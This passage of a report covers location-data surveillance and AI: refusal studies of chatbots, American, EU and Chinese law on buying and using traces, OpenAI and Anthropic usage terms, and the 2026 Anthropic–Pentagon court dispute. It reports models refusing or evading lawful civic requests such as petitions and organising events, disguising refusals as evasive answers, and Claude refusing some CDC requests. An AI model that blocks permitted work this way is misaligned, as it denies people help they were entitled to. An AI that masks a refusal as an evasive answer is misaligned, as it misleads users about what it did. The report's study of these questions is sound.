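The Chinese model Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels. Only the location changed, so general caution can't explain the difference.

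The requests also varied in whose side the citizen was on and whether the citizen wanted help stating an opinion or organising people. These are the refusal rates for the four Chinese companies' models.

| | Stating an opinion | Organising people |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposing the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused requests to organise people 27 percentage points more often on average, and requests opposing the government 15 points more often. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. For non-political events such as a tree-planting day, organising raised refusals by only about eight points. Liu and colleagues connect this to research finding that Chinese censors often leave criticism online but remove posts that could bring people together.

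The models were less selective than those censors, since they also refused 42 per cent of requests that only criticised a government. They could tell criticism from attempts to organise people. When the researchers asked the Chinese companies' models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four did so without refusing, and they correctly labelled 95 per cent of the criticism as not organising anyone.

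A test that counts only open refusals can understate the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries. In Chinese, that gap shrank from 62 points to 18. But 23 per cent of the political answers in Chinese were evasive, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting evasive answers as refusals makes the gap 32 points instead of 18.

The study doesn't show why the models behave this way. The obvious explanation is that Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability, but training data and company choices also differ between countries. American companies' models also refused more often when a request concerned China. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found a similar pattern in ten commercial models. They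 refused 34 per cent of requests for material critical of the authorities in restrictive countries, compared with 14 per cent for permissive countries.

Refusal rules can help a state control people as well as hinder it. The training that stops a police force from getting a profile of protest organisers can also stop a resident from getting help with a petition. A high refusal rate does not show which of these requests a model is refusing. Governments can also influence the rules by regulating the companies that write them.

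### Limits of the evidence

None of these percentages estimates how often chatbots help with surveillance in real life. Hussain developed the requests by trial and error on ChatGPT itself and states that the rates apply only to those requests. Nobody outside the companies knows what mix of requests real users send.

Results for the same company can also conflict. Liu and colleagues adapted some of Hall's scenarios for another part of their study, and the DeepSeek model they tested refused 79 per cent of the 58 they selected. The DeepSeek model Hall tested complied with nearly 80 per cent of the open requests. The model versions, the choice and wording of the requests and the scoring may all have differed, so a ranking from one test is weak evidence of how models would rank in another.

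Changing the setting of a request changes scores too. Emmerson and colleagues put requests from existing tests into simulated workplaces, with instructions, documents and some pressure to finish the task. On their scale of 0 to 100, where higher is safer, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72 to 52, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 86 to 91. The index covers weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation, but has no separate score for surveillance. Rewriting a request can also change which harm it tests. A human reader who checked 16 reworded requests about manipulation thought only eight still tested the same harm.

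Written advice is also not enough to build a working surveillance system. A camera network needs cameras, data, money and staff as well as a design, and the tests don't measure how much closer a chatbot's answer brings anyone to having them. On the other hand, Hall points out that testing the public version of a model cannot show what a government official or a company insider with special access could make it do.

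A better test of surveillance requests could use Liu and colleagues' method of changing one detail at a time. A tester could ask for the same crowd forecast for a football match and for a banned march, then compare the answers. The comparison would show whether a model refuses because of the purpose or because the subject sounds sensitive, and the test would count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful help.

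These tests all cover general-purpose language models that answer written requests, not models trained on mobility data. A mobility model such as MoveGPT may not be able to refuse, because nothing in its input shows why someone wants the forecast. A refusal would have to come from whatever sits between the user and the forecast, such as the Gemini agent that Google connected to its model of areas. The closest evidence is the Swiss study in which a commercial model matched names to location traces, but that study measured how well the agents identified people, not when they would refuse.

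## What the law allows

Laws on location data apply when a company collects a trace, sells it, hands it to the state or trains a model on it. American law sets strict limits on agencies that demand traces from a company but very few on agencies that buy them.

### When American police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant to search for evidence, and a judge grants one only if there is a fair probability that the search will find some. If what the police do doesn't count as a search, the amendment doesn't apply. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they give to a business, such as cheques paid into a bank or numbers dialled on a phone. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Businesses hold nearly all location records, so applying the doctrine strictly would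 leave almost everyone's movements unprotected.

The Court rejected that reading in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of shop robberies had made phone carriers hand over a suspect's location records without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records is a search. It reasoned that the records reveal far more than cheques do, and that people can hardly avoid creating them because modern life is difficult without a phone. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also a search.

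The US Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. In May 2019, a man had robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones recorded in an area at a certain time. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In this case, it first supplied records, without names, for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building in a one-hour period. It then supplied two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

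The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that two hours of location data reveal little about anyone's life. The Court said two hours can show a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic and let police see who attended a political rally. It also held that the amount of data doesn't matter, just as an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

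The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. The majority replied that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn it on, warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and did not explain in the prompt how often Google would record their location. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires agreeing to something, so if opting in removed legal protection, very little would remain protected.

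Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked why two hours of digital tracking should count as a search when an officer could follow the same man in person for two hours without conducting one. The majority's best answer is that an officer has to choose whom to follow beforehand, whereas stored records let police trace anyone's past movements.

Justice Alito, dissenting, objected that the ruling would not help Chatrie, because courts usually admit evidence that police collected in good faith under a warrant. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a legal commentary, predicts the same outcome. Alito also called the procedure obsolete, since Google no longer keeps these records on its servers. But many other companies keep location records. The commentary cites Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect precise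 locations and sets no specific limit on how long it may keep them. Police would now normally need a warrant to demand those records.

### Warrants that cover a crowd

The justices didn't decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid, and left that to the lower court. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled its second and third steps invalid because officers could choose whose records to examine without going back to a judge. The officers first asked for further data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even the shorter list included three people whose records showed trips to homes, a school or a hospital.

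The answer matters for protests, because a geofence around a square during a march would list thousands of people, and good reason to suspect one of them is not a reason to search the rest. Some judges have refused warrants for "tower dumps", in which a carrier lists every phone that connected to a mast. In August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi upheld the rejection of four such FBI requests, according to Techdirt's *3rd party doctrine* page. Other courts may disagree, and the Supreme Court has not ruled whether any warrant of this kind can be valid.

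*Chatrie* also does not change the rules for emergencies. Police trying to prevent an imminent death, for example, may still be able to get location records without a warrant.

### Buying data instead of demanding it

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the police used legal orders to make a company hand over data. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* says courts have not squarely decided whether the Constitution treats buying the same kind of data from a broker the same way. According to *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article written before *Chatrie*, such purchases break no existing statute, and agencies hold that *Carpenter* doesn't require a warrant for them. On that view, an agency can buy data that it would otherwise need a judge's approval to get.

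Agencies argue that buying data involves no compulsion because the broker sells willingly, and that a marketing firm could buy the same file. Rahbar (2022), in *Laundering Data*, accepts that the Fourth Amendment does not regulate open-market transactions, but argues that these purchases violate *Carpenter* anyway. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, likewise argues that the Constitution protects much of the data agencies buy.

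*Chatrie* strengthens the critics' position. The majority wrote that using a phone normally does not mean sharing private information that "then can be freely passed on to the government." If Ana still has a right to privacy in her movements, it isn't obvious why she should lose it because a broker is willing to sell records of them. Similarly, a landlord can't waive a tenant's right against a police search of the flat.

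The agencies can find support in the same opinion. It describes the police as intruding when they "demand" the information, and a sale involves no demand. One of the majority's reasons was that people use Location History as a personal journal they can consult and edit, which Ana can't do with her file at Gravy. Gorsuch's approach is also hard to apply to her, because he relied partly on Chatrie's contract with Google to treat the records as Chatrie's property, and Ana has no contract with Gravy.

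The majority's other reasons fit broker data well, because the records are precise, reach back in time and cover people nobody suspects. A court would probably require a warrant if it cared most about what the data reveal, but might not if it cared most about how police got them. Settling the question could take years, because defendants can challenge a purchase only after learning of it, which seems to be rare, judging by the Texas defence lawyers' answers about Tangles.

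The gap also affects AI companies, since a contract that allows a government "any lawful use" of a model would let it use the model on purchased location traces for as long as buying them is lawful.

### Bills to close the gap

Congress could settle the matter for federal agencies without waiting for the courts. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would ban federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers, under the title "Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act". It would also place a similar limit on intelligence agencies and require warrants for location information. Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill* (2026) summarises the rule as a ban on federal purchases of Americans' data without a warrant. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the bill in March, and the Senate referred its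 version to the Judiciary Committee.

The bill covers only federal agencies, so it would leave out many of the buyers in the documented cases. Police in Tucson or Los Angeles could keep using broker data unless their states stopped them. In 2025, Montana became the first state to bar its agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

The bill's prospects depend on a different surveillance law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection can continue until 17 March 2027 under a court approval given before the lapse. The government wants Section 702 back, so reformers are trying to make limits on data purchases a condition of renewal.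 On 12 November a coalition of 27 groups asked Congress to close the broker loophole and to keep a renewal out of the annual defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026).

The timing of a renewal matters because Democrats will control the next Congress, and Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects them to reform the programme. But the parties are split internally. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want a renewal this year, while Senator Wyden opposes one without major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill. If the renewal passes without the broker ban, reformers will lose their best leverage.

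### American limits on sellers

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so regulators have acted against companies one by one. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, fined AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and T-Mobile $80 million for failing to protect customers' location data. TV Technology's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Levy Fines* (2026) reports that the fines totaled nearly $200 million, including those against other carriers. The carriers had sold access to the data to middlemen, who resold it.

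AT&T and Verizon paid their FCC fines, then argued in court that the Constitution entitled them to a jury first. One appeals court cancelled AT&T's fine and another upheld Verizon's, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the FCC by eight votes to one. The justices reasoned that the agency's orders only state its view and that carriers need not pay at once, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026). Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) contrasts this decision with the Court's 2024 ruling that the financial regulator could not impose fraud penalties through its own in-house proceedings. The FCC can still issue fines, but a carrier that refuses to pay can have a jury trial when the government sues for the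 money.

The FTC has acted against data brokers under its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. Its order against X-Mode in January 2024 was the first to ban a broker from selling sensitive location data, such as records of visits to clinics and places of worship. Later orders imposed similar bans on Gravy and Mobilewalla, and barred Mobilewalla from keeping data from advertising auctions for purposes other than taking part in them. The X-Mode order also required the company to delete its old location data and anything built from them, including models and algorithms, unless it obtained consent or made the data non-sensitive. This precedent is important for AI developers because a regulator can order a company to destroy a model along with the data that trained it.

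However, each order binds only the company it names. The Gravy order also makes exceptions for some national security and law enforcement uses, so it restricts government purchases less than most other sales. A few states go further with general rules, such as Maryland's and Oregon's bans on the sale of precise location data.

A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars American companies from selling bulk location data to buyers in, or controlled by, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. "Bulk" means data on more than 1,000 American devices over 12 months, and the rule covers any location accurate to within 1,000 metres. It applies even if names are replaced with codes. For sites on a government list, the rule covers location data from any number of devices. Companies that sell to other foreign buyers must forbid them by contract to resell the data to the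 six countries.

The threshold is low compared with what brokers trade. RTÉ's reporters received a free sample that would be 64 times the limit if it covered Americans. The rule also covers some models. One of its examples is a chatbot trained on bulk health data that can reproduce the data in its answers. A company that knowingly licenses such a chatbot to buyers from a listed country breaks the rule. The same reasoning should apply to a mobility model that has memorised its training traces, but it would be harder to apply to one that has learned only general patterns.

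### When a trace is personal data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, and names location data as one of the things that can identify someone. A person counts as identifiable if anybody is "reasonably likely" to use some means of identifying them, such as singling them out, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Otherwise the data are anonymous, and the GDPR doesn't apply to them.

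The answer for a given file can therefore change as technology improves. Thees and colleagues' agents put names to many of their test traces cheaply and within minutes, which is relevant to every factor in the test. A company can no longer easily argue that putting names to long, detailed traces would take unreasonable effort, though it can still make a good argument for large counts and scattered single points.

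In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for a sender who has the key without necessarily being personal for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone. In that case, a banking agency had sent coded comments from investors to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that the agency still had to tell the investors that it would share their data.

Suppose Ana's mobile carrier sends a developer location traces labeled with codes instead of names. The traces remain personal data for the carrier, which knows who she is. The developer could argue that they aren't personal data in its hands because it doesn't have the key linking codes to names. But a trace usually shows where a person sleeps and works, so the developer may be able to identify her without the key. The developer's argument is weak for months of precise records and stronger for a single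 day of blurred ones.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing into the GDPR that data does not become personal for one company merely because a later recipient could identify people. A broker that couldn't identify anyone could then claim to hold no personal data, even if its customers could identify people. The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the new definition. The Commission also proposed confirming that companies may rely on their "legitimate interests", instead of consent, to develop AI.

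A developer that trains on personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or legitimate interests. Traces that reveal religion or health, such as regular visits to a mosque or a clinic, face stricter rules and usually require explicit consent. The trained model may be personal data too. The European Data Protection Board advised in 2024 that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. Kouam and colleagues' results suggest that some mobility models would not meet this standard.

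European police follow a separate directive that lets them process personal data only where a law provides for it and their task requires it. Whether they may buy location traces depends largely on national law. National security agencies fall outside EU law.

### The AI Act's prohibitions

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Four of the bans come close to the uses of mobility data described so far.

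| Banned use | How it applies to mobility models |
|---|---|
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated penalties | Could cover a score based on where people go |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone | Covers individuals, not forecasts for an area |
| Manipulation that causes significant harm | Would rarely cover a reminder or a fare discount |
| Live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | Doesn't cover tracking phones |

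A forecast that 4,000 people will fill a square falls outside all four bans. So does a prediction that Ana will attend a lawful march, because attending one isn't a crime. Under the Commission's guidelines, predicting crime by location is also generally outside the crime-prediction ban. Military and national security uses are exempt from the whole Act. The bans would probably catch parts of a system like Xinjiang's if ordinary police ran it in Europe, but they would not stop police from using a crowd forecast to close a station. Other laws, such as those protecting freedom of assembly, would have to prevent that.

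### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats a person's movements as sensitive information. To use such data, companies need a specific purpose, a real necessity and, where they rely on consent, separate consent. Rules from 2023 require developers of generative AI to use lawfully obtained training data. These limits on companies can be tighter than American ones, and the US Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie* that collecting Location History is illegal in China.

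State bodies in China may process personal information without consent to carry out their legal duties. The law requires them to stay within their powers, but the Communist Party, not a court, punished the Zhengzhou officials who misused health codes. An intelligence law also requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so agencies have less need to buy data from companies.

### Training, buying and using forecasts

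| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company train on traces? | Usually, unless an FTC order or state law prevents it | Yes if they are anonymous; otherwise only with a legal basis, and stricter rules for sensitive data | Usually only with consent, and separate consent for movements |
| May the state buy traces? | No federal ban, and courts have not settled the constitutional question; Montana restricts its own agencies | Police need a basis in law; EU law doesn't govern national security | State bodies can obtain data under their legal powers |
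| May the state use a model's output? | Few specific limits on crowd forecasts; stopping a person still requires individual suspicion | Crowd forecasts are generally allowed; the AI Act bans some scoring and prediction of individuals | Allowed within an agency's legal powers, with little independent control |

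## What AI companies forbid, and the dispute with the Pentagon

American law mostly lets agencies buy location traces, so the strictest limit on how they use the data may come from the company whose AI model analyses it. The company can set a model-level norm by training the model to refuse certain requests. Or it can put the limit in a usage policy or contract and rely on the customer to comply, even though the model might do the task if asked. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over a limit of the second kind, first in negotiations and then in two courts.

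### What OpenAI rules out

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI says nobody should ever use the models to facilitate harms such as genocide, torture, biological weapons, and "persecution or mass surveillance". OpenAI also promises not to allow uses that manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life. It applies these red lines to every deployment, which would include government customers.

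The red lines are promises by the company, and they appear in an overview written mainly for human readers. The instructions to the model follow, ranked by authority. Nobody, including OpenAI, can override a "root" rule in a conversation. OpenAI can change a "system" rule for a particular product or group of users, and developers and users can change the rules below that. So the strength of a ban on mass surveillance depends on the rank of the instructions that implement it. OpenAI reserves root rules mostly for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the ranking itself. A request to analyse legally purchased traces doesn't obviously fit any of these categories.

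OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026). The 2025 wording is therefore no longer the latest.

Government work has its own rules. In its undated *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without proper human judgment, and uses that evade the law or official oversight. Its ban on mass domestic surveillance covers four activities:

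- "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring
- inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using them to disadvantage those people
- retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights
- fabricating or manipulating evidence

The first rule matters most for bought location data, but it is the weakest. An agency that buys traces under its own legal authority and follows its own internal rules can argue that its analysis is both authorised and constrained. The second and third rules are firmer because official permission does not excuse a violation. Zhengzhou officials used health codes to block protesters' travel, and using a model to do the same would be retaliation. Working out from traces who attends a mosque breaks the second rule only if somebody then uses the result against the worshippers.

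The principles are also narrower than the 2025 red lines, which named mass surveillance without limiting it to any country. OpenAI defines domestic mass surveillance as a government's surveillance of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. That definition would not cover an American agency tracking every phone in a foreign city, though OpenAI separately refuses to help with gross human rights violations anywhere.

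Another rule forbids AI systems that automatically trigger decisions about an identifiable person's liberty, legal status or access to essential services. It would stop a model from barring one flagged traveller from a train, but not from closing the station to everyone, because a closure doesn't target an identifiable person.

OpenAI leaves so much to governments because it is unelected and thinks decisions about force and privacy belong to governments that answer to their people. It plans to enforce its limits through contracts, rules for the model and oversight tools such as audit logs. It also accepts that in some sensitive settings its ability to see what customers do may "appropriately be limited".

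### Anthropic's rules for Claude

According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Anthropic trains Claude on a set of principles it calls a constitution. These include balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting individual privacy and political freedom, and Claude has to weigh them against each other in each case. Anthropic has also disabled particular tasks outright, such as making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

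Training is one of three layers of protection that Judge Rita Lin describes in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, has weaker protections.

| Layer | Ordinary Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | General principles, plus refusal of some specific tasks | Separate models for national security users |
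| Monitoring | Detects harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervenes | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | Standard list of banned uses | Shorter list for the Pentagon |

By January 2026 the Pentagon's list allowed offensive hacking, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

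Lin found that the ban on the Pentagon using Claude for mass surveillance existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. If an analyst had loaded a million Americans' traces into Claude Gov, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a customer, a contractor or a journalist. Claude's general training might have led it to refuse, but Hall tested only the public version of Claude.

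### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two bans were in force throughout this period.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

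Press reports indicated that the two sides disagreed over whether the Pentagon could use Claude to analyse and combine location and web browsing data bought from commercial companies, according to a release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden Questions Major AI Companies About Federal Contracts After Pentagon Bans Anthropic*. The two courts describe the dispute more broadly, as one about surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, so the detail about bought data comes only from the press. It is plausible, though, because the two positions differ most on bought data. No federal law stops an agency from buying Americans' location data, so a lawful-use clause would let the Pentagon analyse it with a model, while Anthropic's clause could forbid this.

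Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's limits in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He wrote that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's conduct of operations. In a court filing, the company added that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose.

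The Pentagon replied that it obeys the law and that a supplier should not add further rules. Michael also objected to how the exceptions would work. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines, which he called an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits themselves. Still, a ban with exceptions granted by telephone lets a company's staff decide, case by case, what an army may do with its software, so a defence ministry's refusal would be understandable.

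The dispute worsened when an Anthropic executive, speaking to another Pentagon supplier, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. It is unclear from the record whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or technical. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and Claude's abilities "exquisite", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem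 inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal designation letter the same day.

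### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different law. The company sued over both on 9 March, in different courts. The wording of the two laws differs in important ways.

| | Defence procurement law | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
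| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

An American company that argues openly with its customer doesn't look much like an "adversary", but the 2018 law uses the broader word "person". That probably made the Pentagon's case easier in Washington than in San Francisco. It can't explain the whole difference, because the judges also disagreed about why Hegseth had acted.

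Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. She also held that the designation broke the procurement law and was arbitrary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left distrust of the company as its only justification. She found this distrust hard to reconcile with officials' conduct, since they kept negotiating a contract and later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Her ruling also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

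The D.C. Circuit had already signalled a different view in April, when it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order, in which the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war.

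Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found in the September opinion that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk: Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and the argument about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Reuters quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority held that balancing such risks is up to the president and the secretary, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

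Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the 2018 law did not authorise the action, so she did not need to decide whether the action also violated free speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). She disagreed about the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the summary in Clearinghouse's court case database, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

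Both courts judged Hegseth's motive from the same dates. The majority in Washington noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, and that the Pentagon acted only once the talks had failed. Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and that the penalties came the day after Amodei criticised the Pentagon in public. Amodei's statement both refused the contract and publicly criticised the Pentagon, so its date can't show whether Hegseth was responding to the refusal or the criticism.

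Other evidence supports both sides. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before that statement, and tied the threat to the contract clause. This favours the majority, though newspapers had already been covering the quarrel for weeks. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk, which favours Lin. The order that contractors drop all business with Anthropic also favours Lin, because a failed negotiation over one customer's terms hardly required it. The law blog Notice & Comment notes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

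### Restrictions inside the model

The government changed its account of the danger as the case went on. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access a model after delivery. A delivered model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before use. Government lawyers then argued that the company could secretly train "its moral and policy judgments" into a model before handing it over.

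Lin read this as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by signing the contract, since a company that signs could still tamper with its model. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the restrictions inside Claude, though Lin's account of one refusal makes them look less alarming. In 2025 Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

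The majority's worry has some basis, however, because the Pentagon can test a model on thousands of requests but not on every request an operation might produce. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That objection applies to every large language model, as the government conceded in California, so it can't by itself explain why only Anthropic received the label.

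The dispute was over a contract clause that did not technically limit the model, but it led to a ruling that restrictions inside a model can help make its supplier a security risk. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could cite it against any company whose model refuses surveillance work, even one that has signed the lawful-use clause. The court did not order Anthropic to retrain Claude, so the company can keep its rules if it accepts losing the Pentagon as a customer. The loss may be large, as Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

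On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress described the threats it had in mind. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

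The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January order covers every AI contract, so the Pentagon's other suppliers have presumably accepted the lawful-use clause or will have to. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal at about the time Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. In an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was writing as a rival within hours of that loss. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

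Wyden asked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI whether their contracts with American and foreign governments prohibit a list of uses. Full answers would be better evidence than published policies. Anthropic's standard policy, for instance, was not a reliable guide to what the Pentagon could do with Claude.

The public wording still allows a rough comparison. The table applies OpenAI's principles, Anthropic's former Pentagon terms and a bare lawful-use clause to four invented requests from an American agency.

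| Request | OpenAI's principles | Anthropic's Pentagon terms | Any lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile millions of Americans from bought traces | Banned if "unauthorized or unconstrained" | Banned | Allowed while the purchase is lawful |
| Find people who attended a lawful rally and punish them | Banned | Banned if it involves mass surveillance | Banned, because the punishment is illegal |
| Follow every phone in a foreign city | Outside the ban on domestic surveillance | Probably allowed as foreign intelligence | Allowed if American law permits it |
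| Forecast the crowd at a march from anonymous counts | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |

The first row shows what Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about. OpenAI's principles fall between the other two. How close they come to a lawful-use clause depends on who decides whether an analysis is "unconstrained". OpenAI says it will settle such questions case by case, building precedents like a court, but it has promised to share those precedents only within the company.

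The third row matters to most of the world's population. For example, a rule about surveillance of Americans would not protect the European Parliament staff whose phones appeared in a broker's free sample. The last row is a gap in all three sets of terms, because a crowd forecast identifies nobody, whatever the official plans to do with it.

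## Arguments over building refusal into the models

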